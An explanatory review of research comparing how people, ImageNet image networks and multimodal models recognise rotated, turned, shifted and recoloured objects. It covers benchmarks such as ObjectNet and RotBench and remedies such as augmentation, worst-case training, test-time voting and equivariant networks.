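Twenty-four people took part. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by half a second of flickering noise. All then took the test again with no time limit. Ollikka and colleagues also tested five other image networks, all trained on ImageNet's categories, and several models that handle both pictures and text. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

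| | Upright | Turned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

With two labels to choose from, a guess is right half the time, so these scores overstate how many objects were recognised. If a viewer recognises a share $k$ of the objects and guesses on the rest, the accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/2$, so $k = 2a - 1$. On this assumption, people recognised about 98% of the turned objects with unlimited time, 77% at 150 milliseconds and 40% at 40 milliseconds. The five networks recognised about 34%.

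The five networks scored between 91% and 100% when Ollikka and colleagues turned the objects only 10 degrees from upright, so the artificial look of the pictures doesn't explain the networks' failures.

At 150 milliseconds, people scored about 10 points lower on unusual poses, similar to the 8-point drop for a quarter turn at 200 milliseconds in 2018. Without a time limit, people took an average of two seconds per picture and the drop disappeared. But the untimed test also had no mask, showed the two labels from the start, and used pictures that everyone had already glimpsed. Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier glimpse to have made little difference. Comparing the 40- and 150-millisecond tests shows the effect of viewing time more clearly, because the only other difference was who took them.

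### Whose hard pictures?

Nearly half of the rotated pictures were included because a network had failed on them. This matters because *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines (2020)* describes a case in which the choice of pictures reversed a result. In a 2016 experiment, Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At that last step, the share of correct answers dropped by 0.71 for people but by only 0.14 for computer models, so the sharp drop seemed peculiar to human vision. When a network chose the crops instead, its share of correct answers dropped more than people's did.

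Ollikka and colleagues therefore looked separately at the rotated pictures that Noisy Student had labelled correctly. The other five networks averaged 80.0% on these and 54.2% on the rest, while people did about equally well on both. The gap between networks and people was smaller on the correctly labelled half, but SWAG's 82% there was far below the nearly perfect score of people with unlimited time.

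Abbas and Deny found that Noisy Student fails on 14.5% of random poses, but poses it fails on made up 47% of the rotated pictures in this test. Weighting these pictures and the rest by their shares among random poses would raise the five networks' score from 67% to about 76%. This correction is rough because the 14.5% comes from a different set of objects.

The wrong labels may have helped people, too. For the upright canoe, the alternative was "speedboat", but for the canoe that the network had misclassified, it was "toaster". A person who can't make out a canoe may still be sure that the picture doesn't show a toaster. This could be why people scored no lower on turned objects than on upright ones when they had time to think.

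Gemini's score is hard to interpret because, as Ollikka and colleagues point out, its training data may have included the 3D models, which were available online. Google has published too little about Gemini's training to settle this. These 2024 systems are also not ImageNet classifiers, so their results are weak evidence about what a network can learn from ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs.

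### Matchsticks and lampshades

When people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, their scores were similar to the networks', but they failed on different pictures. The five networks tended to fail on the same pictures, and their errors agreed significantly more with one another than with people's.

Some of this difference may come from guessing. When a person guesses between two labels, the result is random, so any errors match anyone else's only by chance. A network always gives the same answer to the same picture, even when its scores for the two labels are almost equal. Ollikka and colleagues also had to combine three people's answers and treat them as one viewer's, because each person saw each object in only one pose. Guessing and combining answers would both lower the measured agreement with people, even if people and networks found the same pictures hard.

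The individual pictures also suggest a real difference. All five networks called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, while most people got it right. People shown a jellyfish for 40 milliseconds had trouble telling it from a lampshade, which has a similar outline and colour, but the networks identified it, perhaps from the fine pattern on its body. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on details. This explanation fits the pictures, but the researchers chose these examples after seeing the answers, and they note that a proper test would vary the objects' texture separately from their shape.

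When images were shown for 40 milliseconds, people often found it hard to recognise objects that pointed straight at the viewer, because foreshortening hides their length. Other objects were hard because the pose hid a distinctive part, such as the face of a watch. Rotating a photograph in-plane does neither, so people should find rotated photographs easier than objects turned in depth. But a few objects, including a parachute, were difficult after in-plane rotation alone.

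### Naming takes longer, detecting does not

Psychologists knew long before these experiments that people need extra time for turned objects. In a 1985 study that Ollikka and colleagues call the closest to their own, Pierre Jolicoeur measured how long people took to name sketches of everyday objects. The time grew in proportion to the angle between the sketch and its upright position. If $T_0$ is the naming time for an upright sketch, then roughly

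$$T(\theta) = T_0 + c\,\theta$$

where $c$ is the extra time per degree. One explanation is mental rotation, the idea that people turn the object upright in their imagination before they recognise it. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had made the idea famous in 1971, with experiments in which people judged whether two drawings showed the same 3D shape.

The longer time doesn't prove that people mentally rotate the picture, and Ollikka and colleagues list other possible causes. The visual system may need to collect more evidence, since coarse and fine details reach the brain's visual areas at different times. It may also need feedback between those areas, which seems to begin about 80 milliseconds after the picture appears, so a mask at 40 milliseconds would cut it off. People may also move their eyes from part to part, though eye movements start too late to explain the improvement between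 40 and 150 milliseconds. All of these would give a difficult pose more processing, whereas each of the five image networks does the same amount of computation for every picture.

In 2006, Rudy Guyonneau and colleagues showed people two photographs side by side and asked them to look as quickly as possible at the one containing an animal. Rotating the photographs hardly affected their speed or accuracy. Detecting an animal is easier than naming it, and an eye or a patch of fur may be enough at any angle. A network could do well on such a task for the same reason.

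Robert Yin found in 1969 that turning pictures upside down impaired people's memory for faces much more than their memory for other things usually seen upright, such as houses. A common explanation is that people recognise upright faces by the exact arrangement of the features and can't use that arrangement when the face is inverted. Inversion therefore impairs human recognition most where people have learned to make very fine distinctions among upright examples. The 16 categories in the 2018 and 2021 experiments include no human faces. Telling 120 upside-down dog breeds apart might be closer to Yin's face test than choosing between a dog and a truck is, but none of these studies tested it.

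### What people do with colour

Delorme, Richard and Fabre-Thorpe reported in 2000 that neither people nor monkeys rely on colour when they categorise natural scenes very rapidly. Geirhos and colleagues cite this work as a reason for using only three observers in their greyscale test, since others had already run similar experiments.

Colour helps people more when an object has a typical one. Psychologists call the yellow of a banana diagnostic because it helps to identify the object, while the colour of a chair or a car is not. A wrong colour slows people down most when the object has a diagnostic one. In one of the closer parallels between people and ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet also lost more accuracy on greyscale photographs when the object had a diagnostic colour.

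People have a further advantage, called colour constancy. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends both on the surface and on the lamp or sky that lights it. In a simplified model with three colour channels, the signal in channel $k$ is

$$s_k = e_k\, r_k$$

where $e_k$ is the strength of the light and $r_k$ the share of it that the surface reflects. Human vision partly discounts $e_k$, so that a white page still looks white under a yellow lamp. One way to do this is to divide each channel by its average over the whole scene.

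Suppose a picture's average colour is (120, 120, 120) and one of its pixels is orange, (240, 140, 20). A filter that multiplies the channels by 0.5, 0.8 and 1 changes the pixel to (120, 112, 20) and the average to (60, 96, 120). Dividing the pixel by the average gives (2.00, 1.17, 0.17) both with and without the filter, so the division removes the tint. Standard preprocessing for ImageNet networks also rescales the channels, but it uses the same numbers for every picture, so it doesn't remove the tint.

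Real colour constancy is less complete than in this calculation, and a tinted photograph on a screen still looks tinted. Viewers can see from the surroundings that the light in the room is normal, so their visual system corrects the picture less. Constancy does not help with opponent colours, because rescaling the channels cannot reverse every colour difference while leaving luminance unchanged.

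The 2018 and 2021 experiments included no tints or photo-app presets, so it is unknown how much a magenta overlay or the Toaster filter would lower people's accuracy. Colour constancy is a reason to expect a smaller drop for people than for networks, but the two performed similarly on greyscale and opponent-colour images, so those results don't support that expectation.

### How fair is the comparison?

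Each experiment had only three to six observers. Geirhos and colleagues defend this by pointing out that each person answers more than a thousand times under controlled conditions, with a calibrated screen and a fixed viewing distance, which an online survey can't guarantee. This gives a precise score for each person but works less well for estimating how much people differ. Most of the participants were students in their twenties, and one of the 2018 observers also co-wrote the study.

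Few people could name a hundred dog breeds, so broad categories make the task possible for them. These categories also hide any trouble people would have with fine distinctions in rotated or tinted pictures. People's scores can therefore be compared with a network's score on the same 16 categories, but not with ResNet-50's 50% on sideways photographs with 1,000 classes.

Experience is the hardest factor to equalise when comparing people with networks. People often see things at odd angles because they tilt their heads, lie down and turn objects over, whereas most ImageNet photographs were taken with the camera upright. A network trained on all four angles lost less accuracy to a quarter turn than people did. The remaining differences are harder to explain by experience with rotation alone. The most accurate networks still fail on different rotated images from those that people find difficult,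 and a person who fails at first glance can look again.

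## Do more data and larger models remove the sensitivity?

Networks trained on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures recognise turned objects much better than networks trained on ImageNet alone. They still make mistakes that people would avoid, and some change their labels when a photograph shifts by one pixel. Their response to strong colour filters is less clear, because most tests cover pose, rotation and position.

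### From one million pictures to 3.6 billion

The 38 networks in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* had between 22 million and 645 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Some were trained only on ImageNet's roughly one million photographs, others on up to 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. Abbas and Deny compared each network's accuracy on objects within 10 degrees of upright with its accuracy on the same objects at all other angles. Every network was less accurate on the turned objects, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and averaging 29.5.

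The ranking followed the amount of training data fairly closely. Networks trained only on ImageNet clustered at the bottom. Those first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of 14 million pictures, did better. Noisy Student, which used 300 million pictures, and SWAG, which used 3.6 billion, did best. The larger of the two Noisy Student networks had the 14.5-point drop.

Data alone doesn't explain the ranking. The smaller Noisy Student network learned from the same 300 million pictures as the larger one but had 66 million parameters instead of 480 million, and it did no better than many networks trained on far less data. SWAG learned from twelve times as many pictures but did not beat the larger Noisy Student network. Abbas and Deny think one likely reason is that Noisy Student was trained on rotated pictures.

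CLIP is the other exception. It did worse than the other networks with hundreds of millions of training pictures, perhaps because nobody had fine-tuned it on ImageNet's classes. It has no fixed output for each class. It converts the picture $x$ and a sentence $t_k$ for each class, such as "a photo of a forklift", into lists of numbers $f(x)$ and $g(t_k)$, and picks the sentence whose list points most nearly in the same direction as the picture's:

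$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \frac{f(x) \cdot g(t_k)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert \, \lVert g(t_k) \rVert}$$

This makes it possible to describe the object's pose to the model. Abbas and Deny tried twelve sentences containing words such as "flipped" and "upside-down". Compared with 80 general sentences, these raised accuracy slightly on rotated objects but lowered it on upright ones.

### What the best network still got wrong

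Noisy Student recognised a forklift at nearly every angle. But it labelled a tank turned by 90 degrees as a shield, a cannon as a harp or a guillotine, and a bicycle, in many poses, as a unicycle. A person might also make some of its other errors, such as confusing a hammerhead with another shark when its head is out of view. Abbas and Deny decided by eye which errors a person would avoid. In the later experiment by Ollikka and colleagues, people with unlimited time named nearly all the turned objects, which supports Abbas and Deny's judgement.

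Accuracy fell further when several things were unusual at once. Turning an object about three axes cost another 6 to 16.5 points compared with turning it about one. When the object was also smaller in the picture, accuracy was 24.5 to 78.2 points below its upright level, and the best network scored 75%. For most networks, a simple product predicted the result well:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{turned and small}) \approx P(\text{right} \mid \text{turned}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{small})$$

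A network that is right on 80% of turned objects and 70% of small ones would be right on about 56% of objects that are both turned and small. If accuracies also multiply for further changes, which Abbas and Deny leave open, a third change with 80% accuracy would lower this to about 45%. Good accuracy on single changes may therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy on pictures that are unusual in several ways.

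Accuracy fell less in a test with real objects. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from videos filmed by people walking around benches, toasters and other objects from ten categories. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower on these frames than on ordinary photographs of the same categories. Four networks, each trained on at least 300 million pictures, did nearly as well on the frames as on the photographs. But walking around a bench doesn't show its underside, so the frames contain few of the poses that caused errors.

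### Chairs on their backs, seven years on

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) is a larger set of real photographs, with 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. Workers photographed objects in their own homes, following random instructions about how to turn the object, where to put it and where to hold the camera. Six ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to the best of 2018, performed 40–45% worse on these photographs than on ImageNet's, even though the objects are mostly centred and unobstructed, which should make them easy to recognise.

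Barbu and colleagues doubted that scale would remove the sensitivity. They cited evidence that accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of training pictures, so each tenfold increase raises accuracy by about the same amount. Developers have since increased the number of training pictures more than a thousandfold, and the accuracy gap has shrunk considerably.

*Xray-Visual Models* (2026) gives accuracy scores, in per cent, for several recent encoders. An encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers but doesn't name what the picture shows. To test one, researchers leave it unchanged and train a single linear layer on ImageNet's labels to do the naming.

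| Encoder | Parameters | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 1.1 billion | 87.3 | 66.4 | 20.9 |
| EVA-CLIP | 18 billion | 87.9 | 71.9 | 16.0 |
| DINOv3 | 7 billion | 88.4 | 79.0 | 9.4 |
| PEcore | 1.9 billion | 89.3 | 80.2 | 9.1 |
| Xray | 2 billion | 89.3 | 83.8 | 5.5 |

Xray, which was trained on social-media pictures, performs best in its own developers' comparison. Parameter count is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model loses. EVA-CLIP is about nine times the size of PEcore but loses almost twice as much, so the choice of training pictures and method must matter a lot.

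The highest scores come from models that choose among written class names, as CLIP does. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced PEcore, reports that the model scored 88.2% on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, slightly more than its 85.4% on ImageNet. Smaller versions of PEcore, with 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters, scored 71.9% and 84.7%. Size probably helped, but the larger versions also received higher-resolution images. The 88.2% isn't directly comparable with the 2019 results, because those networks had 1,000 labels to choose from and PEcore probably had 113. With all 313 ObjectNet classes, PEcore scored 79.0%.

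ObjectNet varies rotation, viewpoint and background together, so a smaller gap doesn't show which of the three has become easier. Some of its photographs may also have ended up in web-scale training data. Barbu and colleagues anticipated this and put a one-pixel red border around every picture so that a reverse image search could reveal copies.

### One pixel to the side

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested a much smaller change. They cropped a 224 by 224 pixel window from a slightly larger photograph, then moved the window by one pixel. This removes a row or column of pixels from one edge and adds another at the opposite edge, much as turning a camera very slightly would. They report that the shift significantly changed the representation, the list of numbers the encoder produces for an image, for about 40% of test images in leading models.

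The 40% figure depends on what counts as a change. Shifman and Weiss found which of 1,300 photographs of the same class had the representation most similar to the image's, and counted a change if a different photograph was the closest match after the shift. The figure is a worst case, so an image counts as changed if any one-pixel shift changes its closest match. They also tested whether the predicted label changed. The table converts their results into percentages of images whose answer changed.

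| Model | Nearest photograph changed, worst shift | Label changed, worst shift | Label changed, random shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 53.7 | 13.6 | 5.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 40.8 | 10.2 | 3.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 34.4 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| open-CLIP | 43.0 | 14.6 | 5.6 |
| DINOv2 | 37.6 | 6.6 | 2.4 |

The nearest photograph is a very sensitive measure. Among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, two may be almost equally similar to the test image, so a tiny change in the representation can change which one is nearest. Labels changed far less often than the nearest photograph did.

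Even so, a huge training set doesn't guarantee stable labels. Open-CLIP, a public counterpart of CLIP, was trained on two billion pictures but changed its label about as often as ResNet-50. This may be partly because Shifman and Weiss obtained its labels by comparison with similar photographs instead of with a trained linear layer. DINOv2 did much better than ResNet-50 but slightly worse than ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network. The large ConvNeXt was more stable than the small one.

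Shifman and Weiss also found a simple remedy for shifts. Before classifying a photograph, a program scores every possible smaller crop by a fixed rule and passes on only the highest-scoring one. A photograph shifted by one pixel contains nearly the same crops as the original, so the program usually picks the same one from both. With DINOv2, this reduced the share of labels changed by the worst shift from 6.6% to 1.3%, but lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%. The method depends on the pixels inside a crop staying the same, as they do after a shift but not after rotation or a colour filter.

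### Can a model tell that a picture is upside down?

Many people now show pictures to multimodal language models, which take images and text and answer in words. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked such models whether a photograph had been rotated 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees counter-clockwise. They used 350 photographs of people, everyday scenes and landscapes, each cropped to a square so that the models could not infer the rotation from its proportions. They left out pictures that look much the same at every angle, such as a tabletop seen from above, and varied the order of the four options between questions.

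The table shows accuracy on the 50 harder photographs, for which three people also answered. Guessing would score 0.25.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
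| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Molmo-7B-O | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Nearly all the models recognised upright pictures, and the stronger ones also recognised most upside-down pictures. None could reliably tell a 90-degree rotation from a 270-degree one. If a model always detected that a picture lay on its side but guessed the direction, its scores for 90 and 270 degrees would add up to 1. GPT-5's scores do, and every other model's add up to less.

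Niu and colleagues tested direction alone by asking whether a sideways picture had been turned clockwise or counter-clockwise. GPT-4o answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of the 300 counter-clockwise pictures and 259 of the 300 clockwise ones, so its answers carried almost no information about direction. GPT-5 was right on 78 of 100. Confusing the two directions therefore can't fully explain GPT-5's lower scores in the four-way test, and they found that it also often mistook sideways pictures for upright or upside-down ones.

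Niu and colleagues gave the models captions, object outlines, depth maps and lists of spatial relations, and asked them to reason step by step, but this made little consistent difference. In one chain of reasoning, GPT-4o treated a 90-degree counter-clockwise turn and a 270-degree clockwise turn as different, although they are the same. Fine-tuning Qwen on 1,000 other photographs raised its accuracy on upside-down pictures to about 0.8. On sideways pictures, losses at 270 degrees repeatedly offset gains at 90 degrees, and then the reverse.

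A voting scheme did better. It turns the picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asks the model for the orientation of each version separately, subtracts the added turn from each answer, and takes the most common result. For example, if the model calls every sideways picture "90" but is right about upright and upside-down pictures, a picture at 270 degrees gets three votes for 270 and one for 90.

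| Added turn | True angle | Model's answer | Answer minus added turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 270° | 90° | 90° |
| 90° | 0° | 0° | 270° |
| 180° | 90° | 90° | 270° |
| 270° | 180° | 180° | 270° |

The majority answer, 270 degrees, is correct. Voting raised GPT-4o's accuracy at 270 degrees from 0.21 to 0.86, but it needs four queries per picture and works only if the possible angles are known in advance. When Niu and colleagues rotated pictures by arbitrary angles, GPT-4o's estimates were off by 61 degrees on average and Qwen's by 89; random guessing would be off by 90.

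### Knowing the angle and ignoring it

RotBench tests whether a model can tell how a photograph is turned, which is a different ability from naming a turned object. A model whose internal responses were fully invariant to quarter and half turns would name an upside-down dog as well as an upright one. But it would give the same answer about the angle for all four versions of a photograph, so it would be right about only one and score 25% on RotBench. If it always answered "upright", its results would match Molmo's row. Molmo's results don't prove that it is invariant, since it may register the rotation and still give its default answer.

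A program could do fairly well on RotBench without recognising anything, just by checking whether the brightest part of a landscape was at the top. Equivariant responses would help with both detecting rotation and recognising objects, because later layers could work out the angle and the object separately.

Results for Google's Gemini models are consistent with the idea that a model can name turned objects well yet often fail to recognise that a picture is upside down. In the 2024 test by Ollikka and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right name from two options for 98% of turned objects. A year later, its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, recognised only 48% of RotBench's upside-down pictures as upside down. This evidence is only suggestive because the two tests used different models and pictures.

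### Tests from 2026

More recent tests also measure reasoning about rotation more than naming. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models judged whether an object had turned between two views and were right 84.2% of the time. On two tasks that asked how far it had turned, they scored 37% and 39%, where guessing gives 33% and people scored 93% and 89%. Proprietary models did better but showed the same pattern.

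*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) asked models what a printed string would read after a half turn, which reverses the order of the letters and turns each one upside down, so "sun" becomes "uns". Accuracy was low. The study tried five wordings of the question, including one that explained this rule, to check whether poor phrasing was the cause.

The newest models are strong at some visual puzzles. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results on 24 kinds, including flat transformations, folding and views of solid shapes. GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the standard puzzles and 80.6% of those built to differ from them. Gemini 4 Argon solved 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 71.3% and 48.7%. These averages don't separate out rotation, and none of the puzzles involves naming a rotated object. Even so, the results suggest that RotBench's 2025 scores may no longer describe the leading models.

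### Which older claims still apply?

Some image networks no longer fail on most unusual poses. Inception-v3 labelled about 3% of Alcorn and colleagues' random poses correctly, while the best network in Abbas and Deny's test lost 14.5 points. The second test was easier, because its objects stayed centred and at a fixed distance, but standard ImageNet networks lost far more on the same pictures. The 40–45% drop on ObjectNet is also out of date for the best encoders. Some networks, such as DINOv2-Base in the 2026 figures, now lose little accuracy under moderate tilts.

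The worst-case finding for rotation, that 41% of correctly labelled photographs have a damaging angle within 30 degrees, comes from ResNet-50. None of these studies of larger models searched ImageNet photographs for such angles, so they don't overturn it. Related evidence gives little reason to think the problem has gone. Abbas and Deny cite a 2021 study by Spandan Madan and colleagues in which CLIP misclassified images after small changes of pose chosen to cause errors. The studies also don't establish how often large models mislabel turned objects with a confidence near 1, as Inception-v3 did with the punching bag.

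There is less evidence on how large models handle colour changes. Noisy Student did better than people on opponent colours in 2021, but the test used only 16 broad categories. Its training included random changes of colour, contrast and brightness, and PEcore's and Xray's included changes of brightness and saturation. This training is a reason to expect smaller losses than ResNet-50 had under the Toaster preset or a magenta overlay, but none of these studies ran the same filters on the newer networks.

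## Can training, architecture or correction at test time remove the errors?

None of the remedies tried so far removes all the errors, though several remove a good share of them. The best defence in the study by Engstrom and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy under the worst small rotation and shift from 31% to 56%. Engineers can change the training pictures, the network's design, or the picture itself just before classification. These changes may add computing time, reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, or discard information that the network could have used.

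### Random rotations in training

Data augmentation is the simplest remedy. Each time the program uses a training photograph, it rotates and shifts the image by random amounts and keeps the label the same.

Standard ImageNet training already alters photographs mildly by cropping them at random. When Engstrom and colleagues left out the crops, worst-case accuracy fell from 31.42% to 16.52%. Adding random rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 24 pixels to standard training raised worst-case accuracy only from 31.42% to 32.90%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by ten points. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet after each kind of training, in per cent. "Worst" means accuracy under the most damaging of the 775 rotations and shifts, and "vote" is an extra step at test time, explained below.

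| Training | Unaltered | One random change | Worst | Unaltered, with vote | Worst, with vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without random crops | 70.81 | 59.09 | 16.52 | – | – |
| Standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 31.42 | 73.19 | 40.21 |
| Random changes, up to 30° | 65.96 | 68.60 | 32.90 | 72.44 | 44.46 |
| Random changes, up to 40° | 66.19 | 67.58 | 33.86 | 71.46 | 46.98 |
| Worst of ten, up to 30° | 76.14 | 73.19 | 52.76 | 74.92 | 56.45 |
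| Worst of ten, up to 40° | 74.64 | 71.36 | 50.23 | 73.38 | 56.23 |

The network trained on random changes did better on tilted and shifted photographs than on untouched ones, perhaps because its training included few complete photographs without black edges. The vote, which classifies slightly tilted copies, raised its accuracy on untouched photographs back to 72.44%, which fits this explanation. But the worst-of-ten networks also trained on tilted copies and lost little or no accuracy on untouched photographs, so the explanation must be incomplete.

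Plain augmentation did far better elsewhere. It raised worst-case accuracy from 2.80% to 58.90% on CIFAR10, and from 15.38% to 28.51% on ImageNet photographs with a black canvas, where rotation cuts nothing off.

The gains can also depend on details unrelated to the object. A CIFAR10 network trained on rotated pictures with black corners scored 60% in the worst case when the test pictures also had black corners, but 41% when mirrored content filled the corners. Training on both kinds of filling gave 57% with black corners and 53% with mirrored ones. Geirhos and colleagues likewise found, on a larger scale, that training on one distortion often failed to help with others.

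### Training on the worst of ten

If a network mislabels a photograph at a tenth of the allowed settings, random augmentation picks one of those settings only one time in ten, and the network learns little from the other nine. Engstrom and colleagues therefore draw ten random settings each time a photograph comes up in training, run the network on all ten copies, and train it only on the copy with the highest loss. The chance that at least one of the ten settings causes an error is then $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

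In symbols, the usual method looks for weights $w$ that make the average loss small, while this one looks for

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{j=1,\dots,10} \; L\big(w;\, T_{\theta_{ij}} x_i,\, y_i\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $T_{\theta_{ij}} x_i$ is the $j$-th altered copy of photograph $x_i$, and the program draws the settings $\theta_{ij}$ afresh each time.

Worst-case accuracy rose to 52.76%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. For 31% of the photographs that the network labels correctly when unaltered, some combination of rotation and shift still causes an error, compared with 59% after standard training. For rotation alone, the share fell from 41% to 20%.

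Training takes roughly six times as long, because each visit to an image needs ten runs to compute the losses and one pass to adjust the weights, instead of one of each. Engstrom and colleagues expect a more reliable search for the worst setting to help further, but trying all 775 settings would multiply the training time by several hundred. Following the gradient isn't a workable shortcut, because it gets stuck at low local maxima of the loss.

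### A vote at test time

Voting over several altered copies of a picture needs no retraining. Each copy is rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the picture's width, and the label that the network gives most often is the final answer. This works because the rotations and shifts that cause errors are scattered, so even if an attacker has found an angle at which the network fails, most nearby angles may still give the right answer.

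Voting raised the standard network's worst-case accuracy by nine points but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by three. Combined with worst-of-ten training, it gave the 56% mentioned above. The running time grows with the number of copies. Voting also doesn't help with an upside-down photograph, because tilting it by 15 degrees leaves it nearly upside down.

### Training on changed colours

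Colour augmentation works the same way, but randomly changes hue, saturation, brightness or contrast instead of rotating the image. Training on the colour change used in the test helps. In 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, a network trained on greyscale photographs made about a third as many errors on greyscale photographs as one trained on colour photographs.

It is harder to tell how much random colour changes help larger networks such as Noisy Student, because Noisy Student also learned from far more pictures. Worst-of-ten training should work for colour filters too, since it only requires comparing losses, but Engstrom and colleagues applied it only to rotations and shifts.

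### One bus from every side

For objects turned in depth, augmentation needs pictures of sides that a flat photograph doesn't show. Alcorn and colleagues rendered such pictures from their 3D models. They trained an AlexNet on the ImageNet photographs plus rendered poses that had caused errors, then tested it on new random poses of the 30 objects used in training and of seven new ones. The table gives median error rates in per cent.

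| Objects | Errors before | Errors after | Errors with confidence above 0.7, before | Errors with confidence above 0.7, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 objects used in training | 99.67 | 6.7 | 87.8 | 1.9 |
| Seven new objects | 99.81 | 89.2 | 48.2 | 33.3 |

The new objects belonged to classes the network had trained on, so it had learned to recognise one particular bus from all sides but not another bus. Because it trained on a single 3D model per class, it could have relied on that model's paint or a small detail of its shape. Alcorn and colleagues think many more 3D models might help, but suspect that networks also need a better way to represent 3D shape.

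### Half a million evenly varied pictures

Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2021), in *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting*, tested the effect of more 3D models and even coverage. They took 40 models in each of 11 categories, such as chair, guitar and plane, and drew each model 1,000 times, for a total of 440,000 pictures. They chose the camera's position, direction, tilt and angle of view evenly from the whole allowed range, and lit each scene with one to four lamps of random colour. All the objects had the same surface material and background, so neither could reveal the category.

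A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures labelled 75% of new random views correctly, and 70% when the 3D models were new as well. Forty 3D models per category were therefore enough for most of what it learned to carry over to new ones, although choosing among 11 categories is much easier than among ImageNet's 1,000.

Madan and colleagues then looked for errors close to correct answers with a method called CMA-Search, which needs no gradients. It starts from a picture that the network labels correctly and tries a batch of slightly different camera settings. It keeps the settings that most lower the probability of the correct label, draws the next batch around them, and stops when the label changes or after 15 rounds. The table shows the percentage of correctly labelled pictures for which the search found no error. Two of the networks are designed to tolerate shifts.

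| Network | Flat shifts of the picture | Camera changes | Lighting changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 82 | 29 | 67 |
| Anti-aliased network | 90 | 55 | 80 |
| "Truly shift-invariant" network | 96 | 47 | 76 |
| Vision transformer | 47 | 15 | 46 |

For 71% of the pictures that ResNet-18 labelled correctly, the search found an error after changing the camera's position by less than 3.6%. The shift-tolerant designs also resisted camera changes better, but small changes still caused errors for about half of the pictures.

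The errors were scattered across all poses with no clear pattern. Upside-down views, for example, weren't noticeably harder than others. Covering the poses evenly seems to have removed the extra difficulty of unusual ones.

Madan and colleagues conclude that unbiased data and tolerance to shifts are necessary but not sufficient. Their evidence is limited because half a million pictures cover this space thinly. The camera alone has ten adjustable numbers, so a grid with just two values for each would need $2^{10} = 1024$ pictures per model. A network that mislabels a quarter of random views is also likely to have an error close to almost any view it labels correctly. The study therefore doesn't show that a network trained on many more pictures would fail in the same way.

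They also ran the search on ImageNet photographs, using another network to redraw each scene from a slightly different position. The search found errors for a ResNet-18 and for CLIP, including a rifle labelled "flute". They give examples but no success rate, and they can't be sure that the redrawn pictures resemble real photographs closely enough.

### Detectors that come in four orientations

Architecture offers a way to guarantee some invariance without any training examples. In a group-equivariant network, an idea that Taco Cohen and Max Welling introduced in 2016, the program makes turned copies of every detector that the network learns. For quarter turns there are four copies. If $R$ is a turn by 90 degrees, the response of copy $k$ at position $p$ is

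$$r_k(p) = \sum_q w(R^{-k} q)\, x(p+q), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, 3$$

Turning the picture gives $x'(p) = x(R^{-1}p)$, and putting this into the sum gives

$$r'_k(p) = r_{k-1}(R^{-1}p)$$

A quarter turn of the picture only rearranges the responses: each map turns with the picture and moves to the next copy, with copy 3's map moving to copy 0. Later layers receive four maps from each earlier detector, so their detectors have four sets of weights. Turning one of these later detectors also moves its four sets round by one place. At the end, the network takes the average or maximum over all positions and all four copies, so the result is the same for all four orientations of the picture.

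This network detects an upside-down dog's head with the same weights it uses for an upright one, whereas an ordinary network would have to learn the upside-down head separately. Each detector produces four maps, so the network needs more computation unless the designer uses fewer detectors.

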